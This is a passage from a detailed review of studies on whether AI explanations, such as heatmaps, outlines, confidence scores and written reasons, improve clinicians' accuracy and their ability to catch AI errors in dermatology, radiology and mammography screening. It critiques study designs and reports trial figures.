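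Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested safety, mainly by checking whether clinicians still accepted the AI's advice when it was wrong, and two of the six found a benefit.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the AI's output | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
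| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions, such as diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias and eight at low risk. Some of the high-risk ratings were automatic, because they gave that rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians. The table also gives a study of four clinicians the same weight as a study of 97. The 118 participants in the largest study were not medical experts, so the total number of clinicians is probably closer to 743 than 861.

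A bigger problem is that the review counts decisions as better if clinicians improved on a baseline, which could be AI without an explanation or no AI at all. If the baseline was no AI, the AI's diagnosis alone could have produced the whole improvement. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of AI advice across medicine, reports less encouraging results. Of 13 studies that looked at explanations and performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse with explanations.

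### What an explanation adds to the AI's diagnosis

One study that Ud Din and colleagues count as an improvement illustrates the problem. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without help, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap came from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several slightly noisy copies of an image. The surgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% without help to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

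The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points. The heatmap accounts for the other 0.8, or seven more correct readings out of 875. The surgeons changed some decisions because of the heatmaps, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

The melanoma experiments by Chanda and colleagues also separate the diagnosis from the explanation. Their AI names the features it has detected, such as white lines or black dots near the edge of a mole, and outlines where it found them. The researchers chose outlines because the dermatologists they consulted complained that heatmaps hid the lesion.

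In the 2024 study, 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, each diagnosed 15 images as melanoma or an ordinary mole. They did this three times, at least two weeks apart: alone, with the AI's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis and its explanation. The main result was their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which rose by about six points with the AI's diagnosis and by less than one point more with the explanation.

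Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tried again with a more accurate AI and a simpler task. They showed only the explanation in which the AI was most confident and no longer asked dermatologists to rate their trust and confidence after every image. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed eight melanomas and eight moles. With the explanation, their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase.

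| Experiment | No AI | AI's diagnosis alone | Diagnosis and explanation | Gain from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain MRI | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 0.8 points, not significant |
| 116 clinicians, skin images (2024) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.9 points, not significant |
| 76 dermatologists, skin images (2025) | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 points, significant |

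The 2025 gain of 2.8 points is small. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so one more correct answer raises a score by 6.25 points, and the average gain is a little under half an image. Results also varied a lot between dermatologists. With the explanation, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 scored the same. The 51 who took part online gained 3.2 points on average. The 25 on site gained 2.3, which could easily be chance in such a small group, though it is close to the online result.

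It is also unclear who benefits most. The intensive-care staff in the Australian interviews expected junior colleagues to need explanations most. But in the 2024 melanoma study, the clinicians most involved in dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) tended to gain more from the explanation. Those who rarely used dermoscopy were most accurate when they saw the AI's diagnosis without the explanation. The explanation used specialist vocabulary, so it may have helped only people who already knew the terms. In the 2025 study, however, Chanda and colleagues measured experience in years and found no link between experience and benefit.

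Neither study can show how many melanomas a clinic would catch. Half of the images in each were of melanomas, and the dermatologists knew nothing about the patients. Doctors had already biopsied every lesion, so the obviously harmless moles common in an ordinary clinic were missing.

### More information on the screen

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) tested whether longer explanations help more than short ones. The participants were 28 US clinicians who work with breast cancer, 17 of them radiologists. They classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, ten at a time. The AI in the study was 81% accurate.

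In the first round, the clinicians had no AI. In the next four, they saw a display that gave more information each time. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reported results on stress and other measures from the same experiment. The ratings below are on five-point scales, and all the figures come from the papers' statistical models.

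| Display | Accuracy | Trust | Ease of understanding | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis | 73.6% | 3.03 | 3.18 | 1.07 |
| Plus a probability for each diagnosis | 74.1% | 2.98 | 2.89 | 1.29 |
| Plus the tumour's location | 66.3% | 3.09 | 3.07 | 1.46 |
| Plus high- and low-confidence areas | 66.8% | 2.89 | 2.71 | 1.29 |

The clinicians were more accurate with the AI than without it, whichever display they used. But the extra information did not reliably increase trust, and accuracy fell by about seven points once the display marked the tumour's location. The fullest display was significantly harder to understand than the simplest and took longer to use. Stress rose significantly only when the display first included the location.

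An inaccurate outline might have misled the clinicians. Fatigue or harder images in the later rounds could also have caused the fall, which amounts to less than one image in ten. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that more detail helps, but weaker evidence that marking a tumour does harm.

The comparison between having AI and not having it is also flawed. In the first round, clinicians chose a diagnosis themselves. In later rounds, they rated how far they agreed with the AI and chose their own diagnosis only if they disagreed. Anyone who leaned slightly towards agreement was therefore recorded as giving the AI's answer, which was usually right, so some of the improvement may come from the form the clinicians filled in.

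### Confidence scores

Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) also examined how clinicians responded to the AI's confidence. When the highest probability on the screen was below 90%, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide than when they saw no probability. This reaction is sensible if the AI is wrong more often when its confidence is low.

Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence scores led to over-reliance, because accuracy was lower with them than with no score. Their figures give little support for this. They report a significant fall of 1.5 points with high scores (p = 0.020) and a non-significant fall of 8.7 points with low scores (p = 0.675). The second estimate would then have to be about 30 times less precise than the first, which is hard to believe when both come from the same 28 people. Swapping the two p-values makes the estimates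 about equally precise, so the paper probably has the p-values the wrong way round.

If so, the clear fall in accuracy occurred with low scores. The most likely reason is that the AI gave low confidence scores to images that clinicians also found difficult. High scores may still encourage over-reliance, but showing this would require an experiment that compares how often clinicians accept wrong advice when the score is high and when it is low.

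Clinicians don't always respond to displayed confidence. In the 2024 melanoma study, the explanation showed whether the AI had found strong or only some evidence of a feature. Clinicians' average trust in the AI's diagnosis was 6.95 out of 10 when the AI was confident and 6.96 when it was not.

### Comparing kinds of explanation

In 2024, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues published a larger experiment comparing two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. They recruited 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest from internal or emergency medicine. Each physician looked at eight X-rays and then saw advice labeled as coming from an AI tool. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice, which was right for six cases and wrong for two.

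Half of the experiment used local explanations and half used global ones, and the researchers randomly assigned each physician to one kind. Local explanations drew a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. Global explanations, which are supposed to convey how the system works in general, showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease and stated that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it.

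| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly worked better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong too, whichever explanation the physicians saw. The small difference between the explanations in these cases could be chance. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true effect of the boxes when the advice was wrong could plausibly be anywhere from an 11-point drop in accuracy to a 6-point gain.

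The physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with a box, even when the advice was wrong. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues call this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, told the Radiological Society of North America, which published it, that relying too much on the computer is a problem "because AI is not always right".

Every physician saw one explanation or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than a diagnosis with no explanation. The explanations were also idealised, because radiologists drew the boxes and picked the typical images. A real tool might highlight the wrong place or match two X-rays for an irrelevant reason.

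Ud Din and colleagues, by contrast, think example-based explanations, such as similar cases and altered images, have the most consistent support, because they make clinicians compare possibilities instead of just looking at a highlighted area. Their main evidence is the 118-person experiment, in which participants trusted altered images more than two kinds of heatmap and were more satisfied with them. But those participants were not experts, and greater trust and satisfaction do not show that diagnoses were more accurate. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians who compared the patient's image with an example did worse than those who saw a box.

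Three small studies of prostate MRI suggest that explanations based on clinical concepts may be more useful than heatmaps. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmap-style explanations poorly, mainly because they highlighted the wrong places. A companion study, also with ten radiologists, found that such explanations did not improve the detection of lesions. In the third, seven radiologists used an interactive tool that explained its output in clinical concepts. The researchers reported better understanding, more trust and more accurate scores on PI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicious areas in the prostate. Ud Din and colleagues treat this contrast as informative, but the third study was small and designed differently, so the comparison is inconclusive.

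Different explanations may also expose different errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* interviewed radiologists about AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread. The radiologists said that one type of explanation let them check individual lesions but did not show why the AI had chosen a particular stage. Another type fitted their clinical reasoning better and won the most trust, but took more mental effort.

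*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a language model's written explanation set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model listed several possible diagnoses, as doctors often do themselves.

### Fixed order and repeated images

In both melanoma studies, every dermatologist saw the explanations last and saw the same images in the same order each time. Chanda and colleagues did not tell them this, and cite research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before.

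Besides any effect of memory, the dermatologists had practised the task and were more familiar with the software by the last session. They may also have been more or less attentive than before. Any of these could change a score by half an image, which is the size of the whole effect in the 2025 study.

Researchers can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of practice by having half of the dermatologists use the plain AI first and the other half use the AI with explanations first. Suppose practice adds 2 points by the second session and the explanation adds 0.8. Dermatologists who start with the plain AI will improve by 2.8 points. Those who start with the explanation will gain 2 points from practice but lose the explanation's 0.8, so they will improve by 1.2. Half the difference between the groups, (2.8 − 1.2) / 2, gives the explanation's effect of 0.8 points. Researchers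 who tested only the first group would attribute all 2.8 points to the explanation.

The neurosurgeons and the breast clinicians also completed the conditions in a fixed order. The chest X-ray experiment avoided this problem by assigning explanations at random. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies and found only one that randomly assigned people to separate groups and calculated in advance how many participants it needed.

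### Location marks as explanations

In several of these experiments, as in Wagner and Schlippe's survey, some or all of the "explanation" was a mark showing where the AI had found something. A hospital whose current tool already draws boxes might read that "local explanations" helped physicians and mistakenly assume it needs an extra feature.

The melanoma explanations combined outlines with written reasons, such as "white lines", so nobody can tell whether dermatologists benefited from the outlines, the reasons or only the two together. For a hospital whose software already marks suspicious areas, it would be useful to know whether adding a written reason to the same score and mark helps, but none of the main experiments here tested this.

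A mark is probably also more useful on a mammogram, where a small lesion can be hard to find, than on a close-up of a single mole, where it mainly shows which part of the mole supports the diagnosis.

### Measuring trust

Most researchers measure trust by asking about it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (2024) found a positive link between explanations and trust in four of seven imaging studies. One of the studies asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations made them more likely to trust an algorithm. Another used radiologists' confidence as a proxy for trust. Neither measure shows how a clinician would act on a suspicious mammogram.

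In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations raised clinicians' trust ratings by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, but the share of images on which they agreed with the AI rose only from 77.1% to 79.5%. The chest X-ray physicians did not rate one kind of explanation as clearly more useful than the other, but they accepted advice with a box more quickly. A hospital that relied on a staff survey could therefore overestimate an explanation's effect or miss it entirely.

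Trust ratings also depend on whether the AI agrees with the clinician. In the melanoma study, the average rating was 7.55 out of 10 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed. For melanomas, clinicians also trusted the AI somewhat more when its reasons matched the ones they had given earlier. A high rating may therefore show only that the AI's output matched what the clinician already thought.

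Agreement is also an imperfect measure, because a dermatologist who would have diagnosed melanoma anyway agrees with the AI without relying on it. A better method is to record the clinician's opinion before showing the AI's output, then count how often the clinician switches to the AI's answer. If a radiologist agrees with the AI on 90 of 100 images but had already reached the same answer on 85 of them, at most five of those agreements show reliance, and those five are the ones worth checking for errors.

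Clinicians can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists described by Ud Din and colleagues, participants often rated their understanding higher than their actual comprehension. A test question, such as what a red patch on a heatmap means, would be more informative than asking whether the heatmap was clear.

### Measuring mental effort

Explanations take time and attention, a demand researchers call cognitive load. Rezaeian and colleagues asked participants about mental demand and stress after each round, using questions from a standard NASA workload survey. As the displays became more detailed, mental demand hardly changed, but stress rose.

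In the 2025 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues used eye tracking to count fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. With the AI's diagnosis alone, dermatologists made 14.2 fixations per image when they agreed with the AI and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the figures were 16.7 and 22.7. More experienced dermatologists tended to make fewer fixations.

The increase in fixations when dermatologists disagreed with the AI is reassuring, because it suggests they looked again before rejecting its diagnosis. The increase with explanations is harder to interpret, because a screen with text and outlines has more to look at. The counts also depend on the equipment, so they are only useful for comparisons made with the same device. For images on which dermatologists agreed with the plain AI, webcams recorded an average of 8.2 fixations and a dedicated eye tracker recorded 19.4.

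*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), a small study of sleep recordings, found that eight specialists did better when they used transparent AI to check their finished work. This took longer, and most preferred to have help from the start, but the result suggests that the extra effort can be worthwhile.

### When more acceptance is an improvement

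Whether greater acceptance of AI advice raises accuracy depends partly on how often the advice is right. When there are two possible answers, such as melanoma or mole, this formula gives a clinician's accuracy:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

An explanation improves accuracy only if the gain from accepting more right advice, p × (increase in a), is larger than the loss from accepting more wrong advice, (1 − p) × (increase in w). Here p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, and a and w are the rates at which the clinician accepts right and wrong advice.

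In the 2024 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, explanations raised clinicians' acceptance of wrong advice from 63% to 67.9%, although this increase was not statistically significant. If the AI was right about 81% of the images, as it was in testing, the overall agreement figures imply that acceptance of right advice rose by about 1.8 points, from roughly 80% to 82%. Accepting more right advice would then raise accuracy by 0.81 × 1.8, or about 1.5 points, while accepting more wrong advice would lower it by 0.19 × 4.9, or about 0.9 points. The net gain of roughly half a point is close to the small improvement that Chanda and colleagues measured.

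Clinicians' accuracy could rise slightly even if they became worse at telling right advice from wrong, because the AI was usually right. In the 2025 study, the AI had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% in testing, compared with 82.7% for dermatologists who saw its explanations. The dermatologists could therefore have raised their scores by agreeing with the AI more often, without learning anything from its explanations.

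The same change in behaviour would have a different effect on screening flags, most of which are wrong. In the earlier illustration, the tool raised 48 correct flags and 149 false ones. If acceptance rose by 1.8 percentage points for correct flags and 4.9 for false ones, radiologists would accept about one more correct flag and seven more false ones. Their accuracy on the flagged mammograms would fall by about three percentage points.

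A screening programme might still welcome that change, since finding one more cancer may justify eight more recalls. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a needless recall equal weight, but few patients or doctors would. Researchers therefore need to report the two kinds of error separately.

Some experiments are designed as if more acceptance were always a success. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (2024), a study of small lung growths on CT scans, hypothesized that radiologists who see an explanation would judge better whether to trust the AI's recommendations and would also use them more often. These two effects can conflict, because a radiologist who gets better at judging a tool with many false alarms should use its recommendations less. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*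 makes the same point about trust. In two of the studies it covers, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust, as a good explanation should.

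## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

An explanation can make clinicians more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. As a made-up example, suppose clinicians judge 1,000 cases with an AI tool that is right in 900 of them.

| | Cases | Correct decisions without an explanation | Correct decisions with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 900 | 828 (92%) | 864 (96%) |
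| AI wrong | 100 | 60 (60%) | 45 (45%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 888 (88.8%) | 909 (90.9%) |

With the explanation, the clinicians made 21 more correct decisions overall but caught only 45 of the AI's errors instead of 60. A reader who saw only the bottom row would miss this drop and think the explanation had worked.

A hospital might accept that trade-off while the AI stays this accurate. But if a software update cut the AI's accuracy to 70% and clinicians kept behaving the same way, they would make 824 correct decisions without the explanation and 807 with it. At these acceptance rates, the explanation leads to fewer correct decisions whenever the AI is right in fewer than about 79% of cases.

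Few experiments have measured how often clinicians catch wrong AI advice. Only six of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review tested safety directly.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

Radiologists can be badly misled by AI advice that comes with no explanation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

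| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice because they also include the benefit of right advice. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the two effects can't be separated. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time on their own, for example, right advice raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. Matching the BI-RADS category is also a strict test. A radiologist who chooses category 5 for a category 4 lesion has made an error, but the woman would normally have a biopsy either way.

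*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the figures don't carry over directly to practice because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system, not a tool they used at work. The experiment is still good evidence that experience offers only partial protection. Five radiology societies cited the experiment in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (2024) when they questioned the common assumption that a human and an AI tool will catch each other's errors.

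Experience seems to matter most for false alarms. In Dratsch's study, inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern among nine readers looking for bulges in blood vessels on brain scans. For scans with a false AI mark, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

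AI errors can also harm clinicians' decisions about what to do next, and an experiment that scores only how they classify images can miss most of that harm. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested 20 radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty. Wrong risk estimates lowered their BI-RADS accuracy by too little to rule out chance, but the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 84.0% to 67.3%. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had identified the right category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

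### Cancers that the AI does not mark

A radiologist who sees a wrong category can at least dispute it, but when the software misses a cancer, the screen usually shows nothing to dispute.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, July 2026) is a University of Nottingham study of whether clinicians catch AI errors. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a tool from Lunit, which marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the tool got wrong, so it missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

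| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 cancer-free mammograms the AI marked | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

In other words, a typical reader caught ten of the 14 missed cancers alone, but only five or six with the AI.

False marks unexpectedly made the readers less likely to recall healthy women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI. Only two did with the AI, which showed three marks scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured readers about areas that already worried them.

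The readers may also have missed more cancers and dismissed more false alarms because they became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. The design can't rule this out, since all ten read without AI first. Eye tracking provides some evidence against it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers' eye movements changed only on mammograms that the AI had got wrong.

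Those changes were small. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, which is about one fewer in a 30-second reading. The researchers interpret this as reduced search effort. That may be right, but one lost fixation seems too little to explain four or five extra missed cancers out of 14. Some readers probably looked straight at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. Telling radiologists to search the whole breast won't help those who have already seen the lesion.

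Another eye-tracking study found benefits from the same narrowing of attention. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%) but spent longer on the lesion (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4), which is efficient if the AI points to the cancer. Their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

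The overall effect therefore depends on how many cancers the tool misses. It missed 35% of those in the Nottingham test set, compared with 20% (12 of 60) in the earlier illustration of 10,000 women. If radiologists' sensitivity to those 12 cancers fell from 71% to 39%, they would overlook about four more. A screening programme would have to weigh those four against any extra cancers radiologists found among the 48 the tool marked.

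Taib and colleagues want vendors to set thresholds that reduce missed cancers without adding marks, but lowering a threshold usually adds them. Extra marks also take time, with a median reading time of 34 seconds for mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds for those with none.

A second reader and a consensus meeting do not necessarily catch AI errors. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) repeated the full process of double reading and consensus on mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it. With AI, even after the consensus meeting, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, which meant 23 more missed cancers. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%, which meant 71 fewer false alarms. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, where nearly all women are healthy, so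 it was bound to discourage recalls in this group.

### Heatmaps and altered advice

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), a study from the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, reports the most encouraging result for heatmaps. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They read the set three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with an AI's BI-RADS-like recommendation, and with both the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap.

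The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category, which produced errors plausible enough to follow. For half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's advice before deciding. For the rest, they gave an opinion first. The researchers counted how often the radiologists followed the wrong advice in the first group, and how often they changed a correct opinion to match it in the second. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the results.

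| When the radiologists saw the AI's advice | Misled without a heatmap | Misled with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding (automation bias) | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After giving an opinion (anchoring) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two least experienced radiologists improved most, and their automation bias fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The two most experienced started at 30.0% and still followed about one in six pieces of wrong advice when they had a heatmap. With only two people in each group, the differences between the groups could reflect the individual radiologists more than their experience.

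The size of the benefit is also less certain than the raw figures suggest. After adjustment, the odds of automation bias with a heatmap were 0.56 times the odds without one. That would lower a starting rate of 36.1% to about 24%, a real improvement but well short of halving it.

Some of the 65 misled decisions may also have been unrelated to the AI. Radiologists often disagree by one BI-RADS category, so a few would have chosen the wrong category without it. This problem affects the anchoring figures less because they count only radiologists who started with the right answer.

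### Why the heatmaps may have looked too good

The heatmaps always came in the last phase, after the radiologists had seen every mammogram twice and been shown 60 altered AI recommendations in the previous phase. They weren't told about the alterations, but a radiologist who noticed that the AI was often one category off would have trusted it less by the last phase, with or without a heatmap. That distrust could have lasted through a month's gap even if the radiologist forgot the individual mammograms.

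General distrust should also make radiologists reject more of the correct advice. AuntMinnieEurope reports that when the researchers left the advice unaltered, accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. It doesn't give the corresponding figure for AI without heatmaps, so its figures can't show whether radiologists rejected more correct advice.

The researchers created the errors by changing the recommendation on the screen without changing the calculation behind it, which raises a bigger doubt. Suppose the model rates a lump as category 4, which calls for a biopsy, and its heatmap highlights the lump. The researchers then lower the recommendation to category 3, which normally means a follow-up scan in a few months. If they leave the heatmap unchanged, it still highlights the suspicious lump, giving the radiologist good reason to doubt the milder advice.

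A real error would offer no such clue, because a model that underrates a lump generates its heatmap from the same mistaken calculation, so the heatmap and the advice will tend to agree. AuntMinnieEurope does not report whether the researchers altered the heatmaps to match the advice. If they did not, the experiment may have tested whether radiologists notice a contradiction that a working tool would rarely produce.

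The researchers could check this with their existing data. Grad-CAM maps usually have a bright patch somewhere, even on a normal mammogram, so unaltered maps would contradict advice that was too low more than advice that was too high. If contradiction explains the benefit, the heatmaps should have helped mainly with the advice that was too low. A new experiment could avoid the problem by using the model's own errors and the heatmaps it produced for them, and by showing half of the radiologists the heatmaps first.

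Pesapane and colleagues describe the study as a controlled demonstration, not an estimate of how often radiologists err in screening. It took place at one centre, and its AI, with 30% of the advice altered, was much less accurate than one a hospital would use. The study still shows that radiologists can reject wrong advice more often when the screen shows them a reason to.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

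Jabbour and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in a larger experiment. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure rather than cancer, and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI models that supplied predictions, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

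The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no AI. When the clinicians also saw heatmaps, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than with no AI. The difference between these figures could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis, which could have revealed the bias, but most clinicians did not recognize it.

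These heatmaps matched the model's fault, as a real tool's would. This is the main reason to give the result more weight than the Milan result when predicting whether heatmaps will help clinicians catch a systematic error. The result may still be too pessimistic for cancer screening, because the participants were general hospital clinicians, and a breast radiologist would more quickly see that a bright patch lies on something irrelevant.

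Evidence from mammography is more limited but similar. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* describes a pilot experiment in which radiologists read 15 mammograms with different kinds of explanation for the AI's suggestions. The radiologists tended to follow both correct and incorrect suggestions, whichever explanation they had, according to a summary in the veterinary radiology newsletter Veterinary View Box. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, physicians given wrong advice also made mostly wrong diagnoses, regardless of the explanation they saw.

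### Which explanation exposes which error

A heatmap can only reveal errors that have a location in the image. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* illustrates this limitation. To stage a lung cancer, the AI must find every tumour deposit in the body and then apply rules that convert the pattern of deposits into a stage. It can make a mistake at either step, but a heatmap can't reveal a mistake in applying the rules.

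Ten radiologists each staged three patients, first alone, then with an AI recommendation, and then with an explanation. The kind of explanation was different for each patient. For each radiologist, the researchers altered one recommendation to create a disagreement.

| Explanation | What it showed | Errors it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Which areas of the scan counted | A deposit the AI had overlooked, or normal tissue it had counted |
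| Feature plot | How the model separated patients in general | A crude rule, such as relying on distance from the main tumour |
| Decision tree | Each step from the deposits to the stage | The right deposits with the wrong stage |

Six of the radiologists liked the heatmap best, mostly because it was easy to use. The feature plot came last, even though it had revealed that the AI was using distance from the main tumour instead of the clinical rules, which is a serious flaw. Participants often blamed the explanation for this and called it clinically irrelevant. A developer who relied on their ratings might have removed the plot and kept the faulty model.

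Only one radiologist changed a patient's stage after seeing an explanation. The researchers suggest that the explanations added little because the recommendation alone often revealed which deposits the AI had counted. All three kinds of explanation made the radiologists more willing to adopt the AI, and this effect was much larger than any effect on their decisions.

A consultant radiologist wrote the recommendations and explanations by hand, so the explanations were clearer and more accurate than a real system's. The experiment therefore shows what each kind of explanation could reveal at its best. Hospitals can still apply it to a real tool by asking which of the tool's likely errors an explanation would make visible.

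### Reasons written by AI

Written explanations can mislead people who lack the knowledge to check them. Xu and colleagues tested AI-written explanations of skin diagnoses on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. The explanations made the public more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, the same pattern as in the worked example. Experienced physicians benefited from the help even when the AI was wrong.

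This fits the 2024 melanoma study, in which the people who knew dermoscopy terms gained most from an explanation. Hospitals that want to give everyone the same text therefore run a risk, because a clinic nurse has little choice but to believe a sentence about an "atypical pigment network" that a dermatologist could verify.

Showing an AI's confidence as a number may be safer than showing a written explanation, though the evidence is unsettled. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a non-medical experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues. People caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation, and 37.5% after seeing only its estimate of how likely it was to be right. But the differences across the four displays tested were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The researchers first published the work under a title about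 a "persuasion paradox", and later revised it to conclude that no single kind of support works for every task.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, go further and discourage asking a model for reasons to show its users. They argue that step-by-step text resembles human deliberation, so readers treat the model as an expert whose judgment can replace their own. The steps may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer, as the tests of written reasoning showed.

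Their case rests on argument rather than an experiment, and it is strongest for text that nobody can check, such as a general paragraph that calls the breast "concerning." If a sentence names a feature and the software outlines its location, a radiologist can look there and find that the feature is absent. Xu's physicians seem to have done something like this.

### Reading first without the AI

The most common proposal for reducing over-reliance is to make clinicians record an opinion before they see the AI's output. The Milan experiment supports this only weakly, since radiologists who decided first were misled in 33.9% of altered cases, compared with 36.1% for those who saw the advice first. Xu and colleagues found a clearer effect. When the advice was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they saw it before forming a view.

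In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms alone and then reconsidered them with AI. They changed 216 of 2,230 readings, or about one in ten, and their errors fell slightly. When residents changed a BI-RADS category, they gave a fairly even mix of reasons. Sometimes the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

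A first opinion doesn't stop people from changing their minds, nor should it, since some changes are corrections. It may be more useful as a trigger for further review. In the German screening study, an examination went to the consensus conference if either radiologist had found it suspicious, whatever the software showed. Under that rule, the ten cancers that a typical Nottingham reader suspected when reading alone would all go to the conference, even if the reader changed their mind after seeing that the software hadn't marked them. The conference might still dismiss them, as the Swedish results suggest.

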